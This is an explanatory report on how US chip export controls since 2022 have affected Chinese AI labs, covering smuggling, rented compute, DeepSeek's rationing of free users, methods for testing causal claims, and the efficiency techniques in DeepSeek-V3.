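# Effects of US chip denial on the safety-relevant conduct of Chinese AI labs

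## What has the United States denied Chinese AI labs, and how short of compute are they?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issues these rules, and over four years it has tightened them, loosened them and tightened them again. The official reason is national security. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses of AI that officials fear. In this report, "chip denial" means the restrictions on buying the chips, on buying the tools for making them, and now on renting the chips abroad.

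Chip denial has left Chinese AI developers short of computing power, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly how short. It has also started a debate about whether the shortage changes what research the labs do, how they release their models and how they treat dangerous capabilities. Judging that requires knowing what the labs lost access to, when they lost it, and how much they obtained anyway.

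### Chips, models and labs

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train a model, the developer runs trillions of words through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it gets slightly better at predicting text and performing tasks. Training a leading model can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users. One answer takes little computation, but a popular service continually produces millions of answers for as long as the model stays in use.

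Both activities use compute, or computing power, which developers measure in operations, chips or chip-hours. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the ones that most labs want, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. A chip's usefulness depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its calculating speed. In training, thousands of chips work on one problem and constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter a great deal. In inference, the model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to read weights from memory for each token, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. Most of the odd product names below reflect these differences in speed, links and memory.

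Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through a website or a programming interface (API).

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer and is owned by the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and a growing number of investors. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM series. Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also build models, and their huge consumer businesses need chips too. These companies' compute shortages differ. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance run large clouds and have the money and foreign operations to look for compute across Asia. Z.ai has been on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist,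 since January 2025.

### Four years of controls

The October 2022 rule required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to export to China any chip that exceeded limits on both calculating power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, exceeded both. Because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, Nvidia could comply by reducing just the exchange speed. Within months it was selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same calculating power. The rule also cut Chinese factories off from American tools and staff for making advanced chips.

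In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed and began judging chips by "total processing performance" and by how densely they pack that performance. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main limit was 4,800. An A800 scores 4,992 and an H800 about 15,800, so sales of both ended. BIS also required licences for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery, which stopped foreign subsidiaries from buying on a parent's behalf.

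The rule left two gaps. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which scores under 2,400 but has faster memory than the H100. It is poor for training but good for inference. The rule also didn't stop Chinese companies from renting H100s that someone else owned in Malaysia. A further rule in December 2024 restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in leading AI chips. This directly hurt Chinese chipmakers, and through them Chinese labs.

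In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence for sale to China, and sales stopped. By July the administration had changed its mind, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences. Chinese companies therefore lost a few months' supply of a chip best suited to inference. The ban had little effect on training, for which the H20 had never been much use. The reversal helped Chinese companies less than it might have, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and pressed companies not to buy it.

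The H200 is a far better chip, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and is good for both training and inference. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could have it. In January 2026 the US began reviewing applications one by one, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US charges a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through the country on their way from Taiwan. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

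EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records that list licences for that number of Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped." Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits throughout. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Kress did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

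Two days later the biggest change since 2023 took effect, an interim final rule, which binds at once while the agency collects comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). It mainly targets remote access, the renting of restricted chips in a data centre outside China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad needs a licence if they know the centre will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule treats Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. An H200 provides about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Data centres networked to work as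 one count as one. The obligation also applies after the sale, so an operator who bought the chips for European customers and later takes on a big Chinese tenant needs a licence at that point. Operators who already serve such tenants have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the US never enforced.

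The new rule leaves gaps. BIS will consider licences case by case, so the rule's strictness will depend on the officials who apply it. Chips for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product, are exempt, and somebody will have to check that they are not also used to train language models. As written, the rule also seems to let a Chinese company rent several small, unconnected clusters. Those would work for inference but poorly for one large training run, which fits the rule's declared aim of making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company can also build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. A separate rule, which would extend the blacklist to affiliates of the companies on it, is suspended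 until 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have had three ways around the rules, one of which is buying chips before they are restricted. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, had assembled about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. Each later rule restricted chips that had been legal until then, so Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025. Those purchases remain lawful and the chips still work, but they are aging, and a stock that was impressive in 2023 is modest by 2026 standards.

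Smuggling means getting restricted chips into China without a licence, usually through a little-known company in a third country that orders more servers than it appears to need. The best-documented suspect is Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean firm with close ties to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) compiles reporting that the firm imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the firm in late 2025, it could find only about 86,000 of them, though it later said that visits to more warehouses had turned up "substantially" all the rest. Megaspeed denies smuggling, but the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in November 2026.

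In a similar case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. In another, according to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot rented banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

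Individual cases do not add up to a total, so the total has to be estimated. SemiAnalysis tracks chip production and shipments for paying clients. Its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the electricity that the chips draw, and the industry now sizes data centres this way. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the American limits. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the figure to a number of chips by assuming that each draws one kilowatt. An H100 draws more than that once its share of server and cooling power is included, and newer chips draw more still, so 1.5 gigawatts probably corresponds to nearer one million chips, or fewer.

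SemiAnalysis keeps most of its data private, but Nanos and colleagues published the part that comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it first shipped it, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, also fall under the same customs code. Prices are more telling, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of a server full of AI chips and far more than an ordinary server costs. Average prices rose sharply in 2026, and SemiAnalysis values the suspicious trade that year at $11 billion or more. This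 is good evidence that AI servers are entering China in bulk through Southeast Asia, but weaker evidence for the specific figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which rests on the private data.

Renting chips was generally legal until November 2026, provided that neither their owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed also bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of all the AI compute available to China. The rest would come from old stockpiles, H20s, licensed H200s and Chinese-made chips.

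So for three years chip denial was much leakier than the text of the rules suggests. The labs' conduct in those years was that of companies whose access to good chips was expensive, insecure and legally awkward, not of companies with no access. That access may now be shrinking quickly. Nanos and colleagues report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put loans for such projects on hold. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the tighter supply to hurt the labs in the short term. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) forecasts that strict enforcement would double the American lead in compute in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms have to twelve times.

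### Beijing's restrictions and Huawei's chips

Beijing, like Washington, has kept Nvidia chips out of China. It wants Chinese companies to depend on domestic suppliers, and it has held back imports that the United States had already approved. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, even as the number of licensed buyers grew. In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

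By November, several big internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne. This fits Grunewald's estimate that a total of some 40,000 had entered the mainland. Around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already passed US export controls.

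The figure of 600,000 is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed China sales for the quarter to 25 October, which works out to $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 sells for. Either most of the chips had not yet been counted in Nvidia's sales for that quarter or the figure is too high. But even a quarter of that number would be nearly four times what reached the mainland, so some of the 2026 shortage was Beijing's choice rather than a direct result of chip denial. Beijing plausibly pushes self-reliance so hard because the United States cut off supply in the first place. In that case chip denial was an indirect cause, working through Chinese industrial policy, and the labs had no say in either policy.

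The policy assumes that Chinese chips can fill the gap. The main candidate is Huawei's Ascend line, followed by Cambricon. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that both should take a much larger share of the country's AI servers as Nvidia retreats. They could gain share and still not supply enough chips. Huawei cannot fully meet demand at home and is limiting supply abroad for that reason, according to a Reuters story summarised by the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение in *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026).

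Rising chip prices also suggest a shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and that Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. The immediate cause is a sharp rise in the cost of high-bandwidth memory. American controls on that memory and on chipmaking tools make it harder for Chinese manufacturers to ease the shortage by expanding production, so chip denial also affects the labs through their domestic suppliers.

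### The shortage as the labs feel it

In mid-November 2026, DeepSeek's free app began showing a notice citing insufficient computing power when people opened old conversations. Users could not resume long chats that had been idle for more than seven days, and some were blocked after 72 hours. A single input was limited to about 40,000 characters. There was also a daily quota, which some people exhausted in under two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). DeepSeek had tightened a few things in May, mainly to stop people from running automated programs through the free service, but *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, describes the November restrictions as the first real limit on free users since the company's founding.

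An idle chat uses no processor time, but the rule about idle chats exists because reviving one takes much more computing than continuing an active one. The model needs the whole conversation to answer each new message. While a chat is active, the server keeps a cache of intermediate results, so it doesn't have to process the earlier turns again. DeepSeek clears that cache after some hours or days. If a user then revives a 200,000-character conversation to type "hello", the servers must process all of it from the beginning. *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 差评, calculates that this takes as much computing as about 15 to 40 ordinary turns.

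This is a shortage of compute for inference, and its most immediate cause is popularity. Use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models, rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in a week of mid-September to 59.2 trillion in the week to 15 November, the most of any model in the world. The figures come from *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (冀, 2026), a report by the business outlet Yicai. Any company whose traffic nearly quadruples in two months may run out of servers, even if it can buy chips freely. The November rule cannot explain the limits either, because they appeared before it took effect and existing rental contracts have until February. Chip denial probably slows the recovery, since an American company could order more Nvidia servers, while DeepSeek has to wait for Ascends, hope for H200s or rent chips abroad.

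DeepSeek also chose to handle the shortage by limiting its free app and website. The paid API has separate rules, and the company offers no subscription that would exempt app users from the quota. Industry observers cited by 冀 see a trade-off between training new models, serving the API and providing free chat, all of which compete for the same chips.

The training shortage is harder to see from outside, because users don't notice when a lab decides against an experiment. The best testimony comes from Liang, who told investors in July 2026 that the team knew the direction and knew how to train, and that computing resources were what really held it back. Liang was raising money at the time, so he had good reason to describe a problem that money could help to solve. Still, DeepSeek reportedly closed a second round in October worth 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $16 billion, and was rationing free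 chat a month later. Data centres take time to build, so rationing that soon after the round is weak evidence of a chip shortage. If the limits are still there a year from now, it will be hard to attribute them to anything but the supply of chips.

The two shortages also have different remedies. Inference can run on H20s, Ascends, and clusters that aren't connected to each other. A large training run needs thousands of strong chips with fast links in one place, and for Chinese labs that has mostly meant Nvidia hardware they stockpiled, smuggled or rented. The 2025 ban on the H20 hurt inference. The November 2026 rule targets training, and if BIS enforces it, a lab could have enough compute to serve its current model but too little to train the next one.

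Commentators have suggested that this shortage changed the labs' conduct in three ways. The labs may have turned to efficiency research to get more capability out of the chips they had, because they could not buy enough new ones. They may have released open weights so that others could run the models on their own hardware, because the labs could not serve users worldwide from their own data centres. And they may have engaged less with the safety norms that Western labs and institutes were developing, because they had little compute to spare for safety testing and the American government treated them as adversaries.

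## What evidence could show that chip denial caused a change in conduct?

The usual argument that chip denial changed Chinese labs' conduct is that the change came after the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarce computing power forced Chinese engineers to innovate, so the controls may have sped up the progress Washington wanted to slow. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper, reports that AI benchmark scores rose after successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips. But scores have risen in every country with a serious AI industry since 2022, so we would expect a rise even if the restrictions had no effect.

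The timing makes the effect of chip denial especially hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, and Chinese labs rushed to build competitors. Many started from Llama, the open-weight model Meta released in early 2023, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). A lab that learned by building on someone else's open model may publish its own for reasons unrelated to chips.

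China also began to regulate chatbots. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), companies that offer AI to the Chinese public must follow rules on content, data, labelling and incidents. Those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Research and internal use are exempt. A lab may therefore choose its pre-launch tests to match what the regulator checks. Venture funding for Chinese start-ups also shrank in the same years, and a shortage of money makes a lab economise in much the same way as a shortage of chips.

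Ideally, one would compare the labs' conduct with what it would have been over the same four years without controls. Nobody can observe that world, and it is hard even to describe. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) tries to describe it for chipmaking. In its account, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits, if the Netherlands had not blocked a sale in 2019. SMIC would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Chinese labs might then be running on plentiful Chinese chips, rather than just having more Nvidia chips than they do today.

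Without the missing world, there are five partial tests: timing, dose, comparison, testimony and reversal.

### Timing and dose

If chip denial caused a practice, the practice should have begun or sped up after the controls. Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one. For example, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces Beijing's official support for open, collaborative innovation back to 2015, so the controls can't have started that support, though they may have strengthened it.

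Timing is hard to use as evidence because chip denial has no single start date. The rules tightened in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and April 2025, and again in November 2026 with the rule on remote access, so almost anything a lab does will come soon after one of those dates. Stockpiles also delayed the effects. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, released around the turn of 2025, on H800s, which had been off sale for more than a year. A lab that changed course in November 2022 was at most reacting to an expected shortage, and may well have been reacting to ChatGPT. A fair timing test has to name the rule, the chip it removed and the likely delay before anyone looks at the results. The H20 ban, for instance, should have affected how labs served users but hardly affected how they trained models.

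The dose test is whether the labs with the worst chip shortages changed most. Meinhardt and colleagues write that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai face tighter limits on compute than Alibaba, and that each concentrates on a single flagship model while Alibaba maintains families of models in many sizes. This difference may be a dose effect, but it may also reflect that the three are small, young companies, since a start-up with all the chips it wanted might well concentrate on one model too.

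It's also hard to know how much computing power the controls denied each lab. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI clusters, covers only 10% to 20% of China's computing performance, and suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, particularly if they were using smuggled chips. Knowing that a lab is under the controls is a poor substitute for measuring its shortage, because a researcher under them can still be better equipped than most foreign colleagues. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) ranked papers at leading language-processing conferences by the GPU capacity they reported. Of the papers with Chinese authors, 30.4% were in the top fifth for their year, the highest share of any country. Conference papers need far less hardware than a frontier model, though, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek has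 enough chips. AI Frontiers also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused, many of them in badly run state-owned data centres, so a national total is weak evidence of any one lab's shortage.

### Comparison with labs outside China

The comparison test is whether labs that could buy chips freely did the same thing. For example, DeepSeek is famous for using mixture-of-experts, a model design that saves computation by using only a small part of the parameters for each piece of text. But the French company Mistral, which was not denied chips, had already used the design in its Mixtral model. Controls may still have made Chinese labs adopt it faster or take it further, but we need quantitative evidence to determine how much.

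The standard method is difference-in-differences. In an invented example, 20% of restricted labs follow some practice before the controls, and 60% do a few years later. Among unrestricted labs, the share rises from 20% to 45% over the same period.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted labs | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| Unrestricted labs | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
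| Gap between them | 0 points | 15 points | 15 points |

The practice gained 40 points among the restricted labs and 25 points among labs that faced no controls, so something other than the controls was spreading it. The 15-point difference is the most that can be credited to the controls, and only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Economists call this condition "parallel trends".

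The condition is very doubtful for AI labs, first because there are so few of them. If the invented example had 20 labs in each group, the 15-point gap would amount to three labs, and its standard error (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move it) would be about 16 points, which is more than the gap. The real numbers are smaller. Meinhardt and colleagues count "more than a dozen" Chinese organisations that release powerful open models.

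The groups also differ in many ways besides their chips. Chinese labs have different regulators, investors and customers from American ones, and several of the best known are younger. If the restricted labs would have gained 35 points anyway, the controls account for only 5. Economists usually handle such differences by matching each restricted firm with a similar unrestricted one from the same country. That isn't possible here, because since October 2023 the chip rules have covered every company headquartered in China. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) explain in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that when every firm in an industry is already under the policy, no comparable firm is left to show what would have happened without it, so researchers have to use a model to guess.

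The comparison is even less reliable because the two groups of labs copy each other. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's o1 and took up the same idea of reasoning at length before answering. In *Silent Saboteurs*, a Rhodium Group report, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) expected developers outside China to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency methods and build bigger models with them. If 10 of the unrestricted labs' 25 points in the example came from copying something that the controls had prompted in China, the background trend was only 15 points. The controls' true effect was then 25 points, more than the 15-point difference between the groups.

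### What founders say, and what happens when supply loosens

Founders know more than outsiders do about why they made their decisions, but they also have reasons to present them in a certain way. AI Frontiers quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". That statement is more credible than the similar one he made to investors in July 2026, because in 2024 his own hedge fund was financing DeepSeek and he had less to gain from saying so.

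Even so, Liang described a shortage without saying that it made DeepSeek publish its weights or skip a safety test. Founders may also deny having had a plan. In a July 2024 interview, which MR Online published in translation, Liang said that DeepSeek had set off China's AI price war by accident.

Other executives' statements call for the same caution. *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025) reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, played the controls down, citing open-source design and chip packaging. Huawei sells the main substitute for Nvidia's chips and benefits if customers believe him. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI or raise its cost, which is useful for a cloud company to tell its customers. Testimony is most credible when it goes against the speaker's interests,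 so DeepSeek's notice to users that it had run out of computing power is better evidence of a shortage than anything Liang told investors.

The most convincing test would be whether a practice weakens when chip supply recovers, as it should if the shortage caused it. The US has loosened its rules twice. It approved the H20 again in July 2025 (Geopolitechs, *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*), and President Trump announced licences for the H200 that December (Brookings, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*). Neither change provided a good test, because Beijing kept Chinese companies from taking full advantage of it.

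Chip controls may have caused a practice even if a lab continues it after getting more chips. A lab that has learned to train efficiently has no reason to stop, and a lab that won its following with open models would annoy those followers by closing them. But if a lab dropped a practice soon after a large chip delivery, that would be strong evidence that the shortage had caused it.

### What researchers have measured

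Jin and colleagues come closest to addressing this question. They counted forks, which are copies of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The gap was widest around the export rules. They also compared these projects with unrelated software to account for any general rise in Chinese programming.

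I would not lean on this result, one might say, but the details matter more than the verdict.

The sorting by nationality is crude. Jin and colleagues had no locations, so they counted any fork (a copy of a project) made up to the 17th hour of the day as Chinese and any later one as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so a fork made in New York in the morning probably counts as Chinese. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American factories and took no chips from Chinese labs. DeepSeek-V3 was released in the weeks after the December 2024 rule, which gave Chinese programmers a lot of new material to fork. A shortage also could not have caused a response within five weeks, because the labs still had their stockpiles. At best, programmers in general, rather than the labs, were responding to the news.

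The same study finds that Chinese papers on efficient AI increased relative to American ones after October 2022. But it compares the number of efficiency papers rather than their share of all AI papers, and China's total output was growing faster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tenth of each country's AI papers are about efficiency. If China's total grows from 1,000 to 3,000 and America's from 1,000 to 2,000, China ends up with 100 more efficiency papers than America without any change in its researchers' priorities.

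Economists have better data on ordinary companies, but their results seem to conflict. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, matched 182 Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones. Listing cut a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses and found that research spending at the affected importers rose by 49.1% and patenting by 41.3%. This second study has an unusually good control group because officials dropped 18 of the draft rule's 77 product categories after a review, which allowed a comparison between importers of the restricted products and importers of the dropped ones.

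Both results can be right. In the World Bank study, the whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, while listed firms without such partners filed more patents than before. Companies seem to do more of their own research after losing a supplier, but their research seems to suffer when they lose collaborators. For most AI labs, chip denial is closer to losing a supplier, so a shortage could plausibly stimulate research. But a patent count can't show whether that research was about efficiency, and AI labs publish much of their best work without patenting it.

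Other studies measure outcomes less directly related to the labs' conduct. Albertson and colleagues found that listing cut Chinese firms' revenue by 58% and employment by 33% without making them noticeably more likely to fail. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%, while other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2%. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence of harm to 30 chip companies in the United States and allied countries. None of these studies recorded which models a lab tested for dangerous abilities, what it disclosed or why it released the weights. The evidence on those decisions comes from the records of a handful of companies, which have to be examined case by case.

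## Did the shortage make Chinese labs more efficient?

DeepSeek is the best case to start with because it has published detailed accounts of how it built its models and on what hardware. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which roughly matched GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and put the cost of training it at $5.6 million. The savings came from several separate techniques, and only some of them have much to do with the shortcomings of the chips that American export controls had left DeepSeek with. This only partly supports the conclusion many people drew, that the controls had forced the company to be frugal.

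### What was wrong with the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down for China. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Nvidia also slowed the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but not for language models. At the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that language models use, an H800 is as fast as an H100.

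Each server holds eight chips. An H800 can send 200 gigabytes per second to another chip in its own server, while an H100 can send 450. Traffic between servers runs over a different network, InfiniBand, which Nvidia did not have to slow down, so either chip can send about 50 gigabytes per second to a chip in another server. The two networks are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes the controls look responsible for more of DeepSeek's engineering than they were.

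### How V3 saved computation and memory

V3's biggest saving comes from its mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts. For each token, a router picks the eight that look most relevant, and a ninth, shared expert always runs. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

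The experts don't fit on one chip, so DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. With random routing, a token's eight experts would be in 5.3 different servers on average, and sometimes in all eight. DeepSeek limited the router to four servers per token. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each of those servers, and the faster links inside each server then carry it to the right chips.

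This limit reduces traffic on InfiniBand, the network that connects servers for both the H800 and the H100. It helps because the links inside a server are faster than the links between servers, four times as fast with H800s and nine times as fast with H100s. A lab with H100s would have had at least as much reason to use it.

Another choice does result from the slower internal links. Labs often use tensor parallelism, which splits each large multiplication across the chips in a server and requires them to exchange results constantly. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided it in training because the H800's links made it inefficient. Without it, the company had to save memory in other ways. For example, it discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

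Even with the routing limit, V3 would have spent about as much time moving data between servers as computing. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe that feeds batches of text into the model from both ends at once, so the chips can compute on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. This hides nearly all of the delay, but the chips have to hold two copies of the parameters, and each H800 has to use 20 of its 132 processing units for traffic instead of computation.

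DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In principle that doubles the speed and halves the memory, but an 8-bit format can represent only 256 values. One unusually large number in a block of data forces the whole block onto a coarser scale, so the small numbers lose detail. DeepSeek therefore gave every group of 128 numbers its own scale. The chip also rounds too coarsely when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests, so the engineers moved the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. The rounding problem affects H100s too, and Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, so any lab could have used the same fix, but DeepSeek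 was the first developer of large open models to do so.

The last big saving is in memory when the model serves users. The cache for an active chat grows with every token. In the standard design, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each of its attention heads, the parts of the model that look back at earlier text. V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each list:

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer

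Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, compresses all the keys and values into one short list and reconstructs what it needs from that. It stores 512 compressed numbers and another 64 that record the token's position:

512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer

That is 57 times fewer numbers to store for each token. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a token takes up about 70 kilobytes of memory instead of 4 megabytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 7 gigabytes rather than 400, which fits within the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H800.

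The factor of 57 overstates DeepSeek's advantage, though, because its competitors had already abandoned the standard design. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B let several heads share the same keys and values. They needed 327 and 516 kilobytes per token, by Zhao and colleagues' figures, so V3's advantage over them was about five- to sevenfold. The technique lets each chip serve more people. Because the H800 has as much memory as the H100, the controls could have motivated the technique only by limiting how many chips DeepSeek had. A company that simply wanted to charge less would have found it just as attractive.

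DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because of a defect that Nvidia put into the chip to satisfy the American rules, but the routing limit, 8-bit training and the compressed cache save money on any chip. DeepSeek may also have had too few chips, as well as slower ones. Zhao and colleagues built a network design that could connect 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

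### What the $5.6 million paid for

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the weights. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The rule leaves out some of the operations in attention. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token gives a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is close enough to the rule's estimate.

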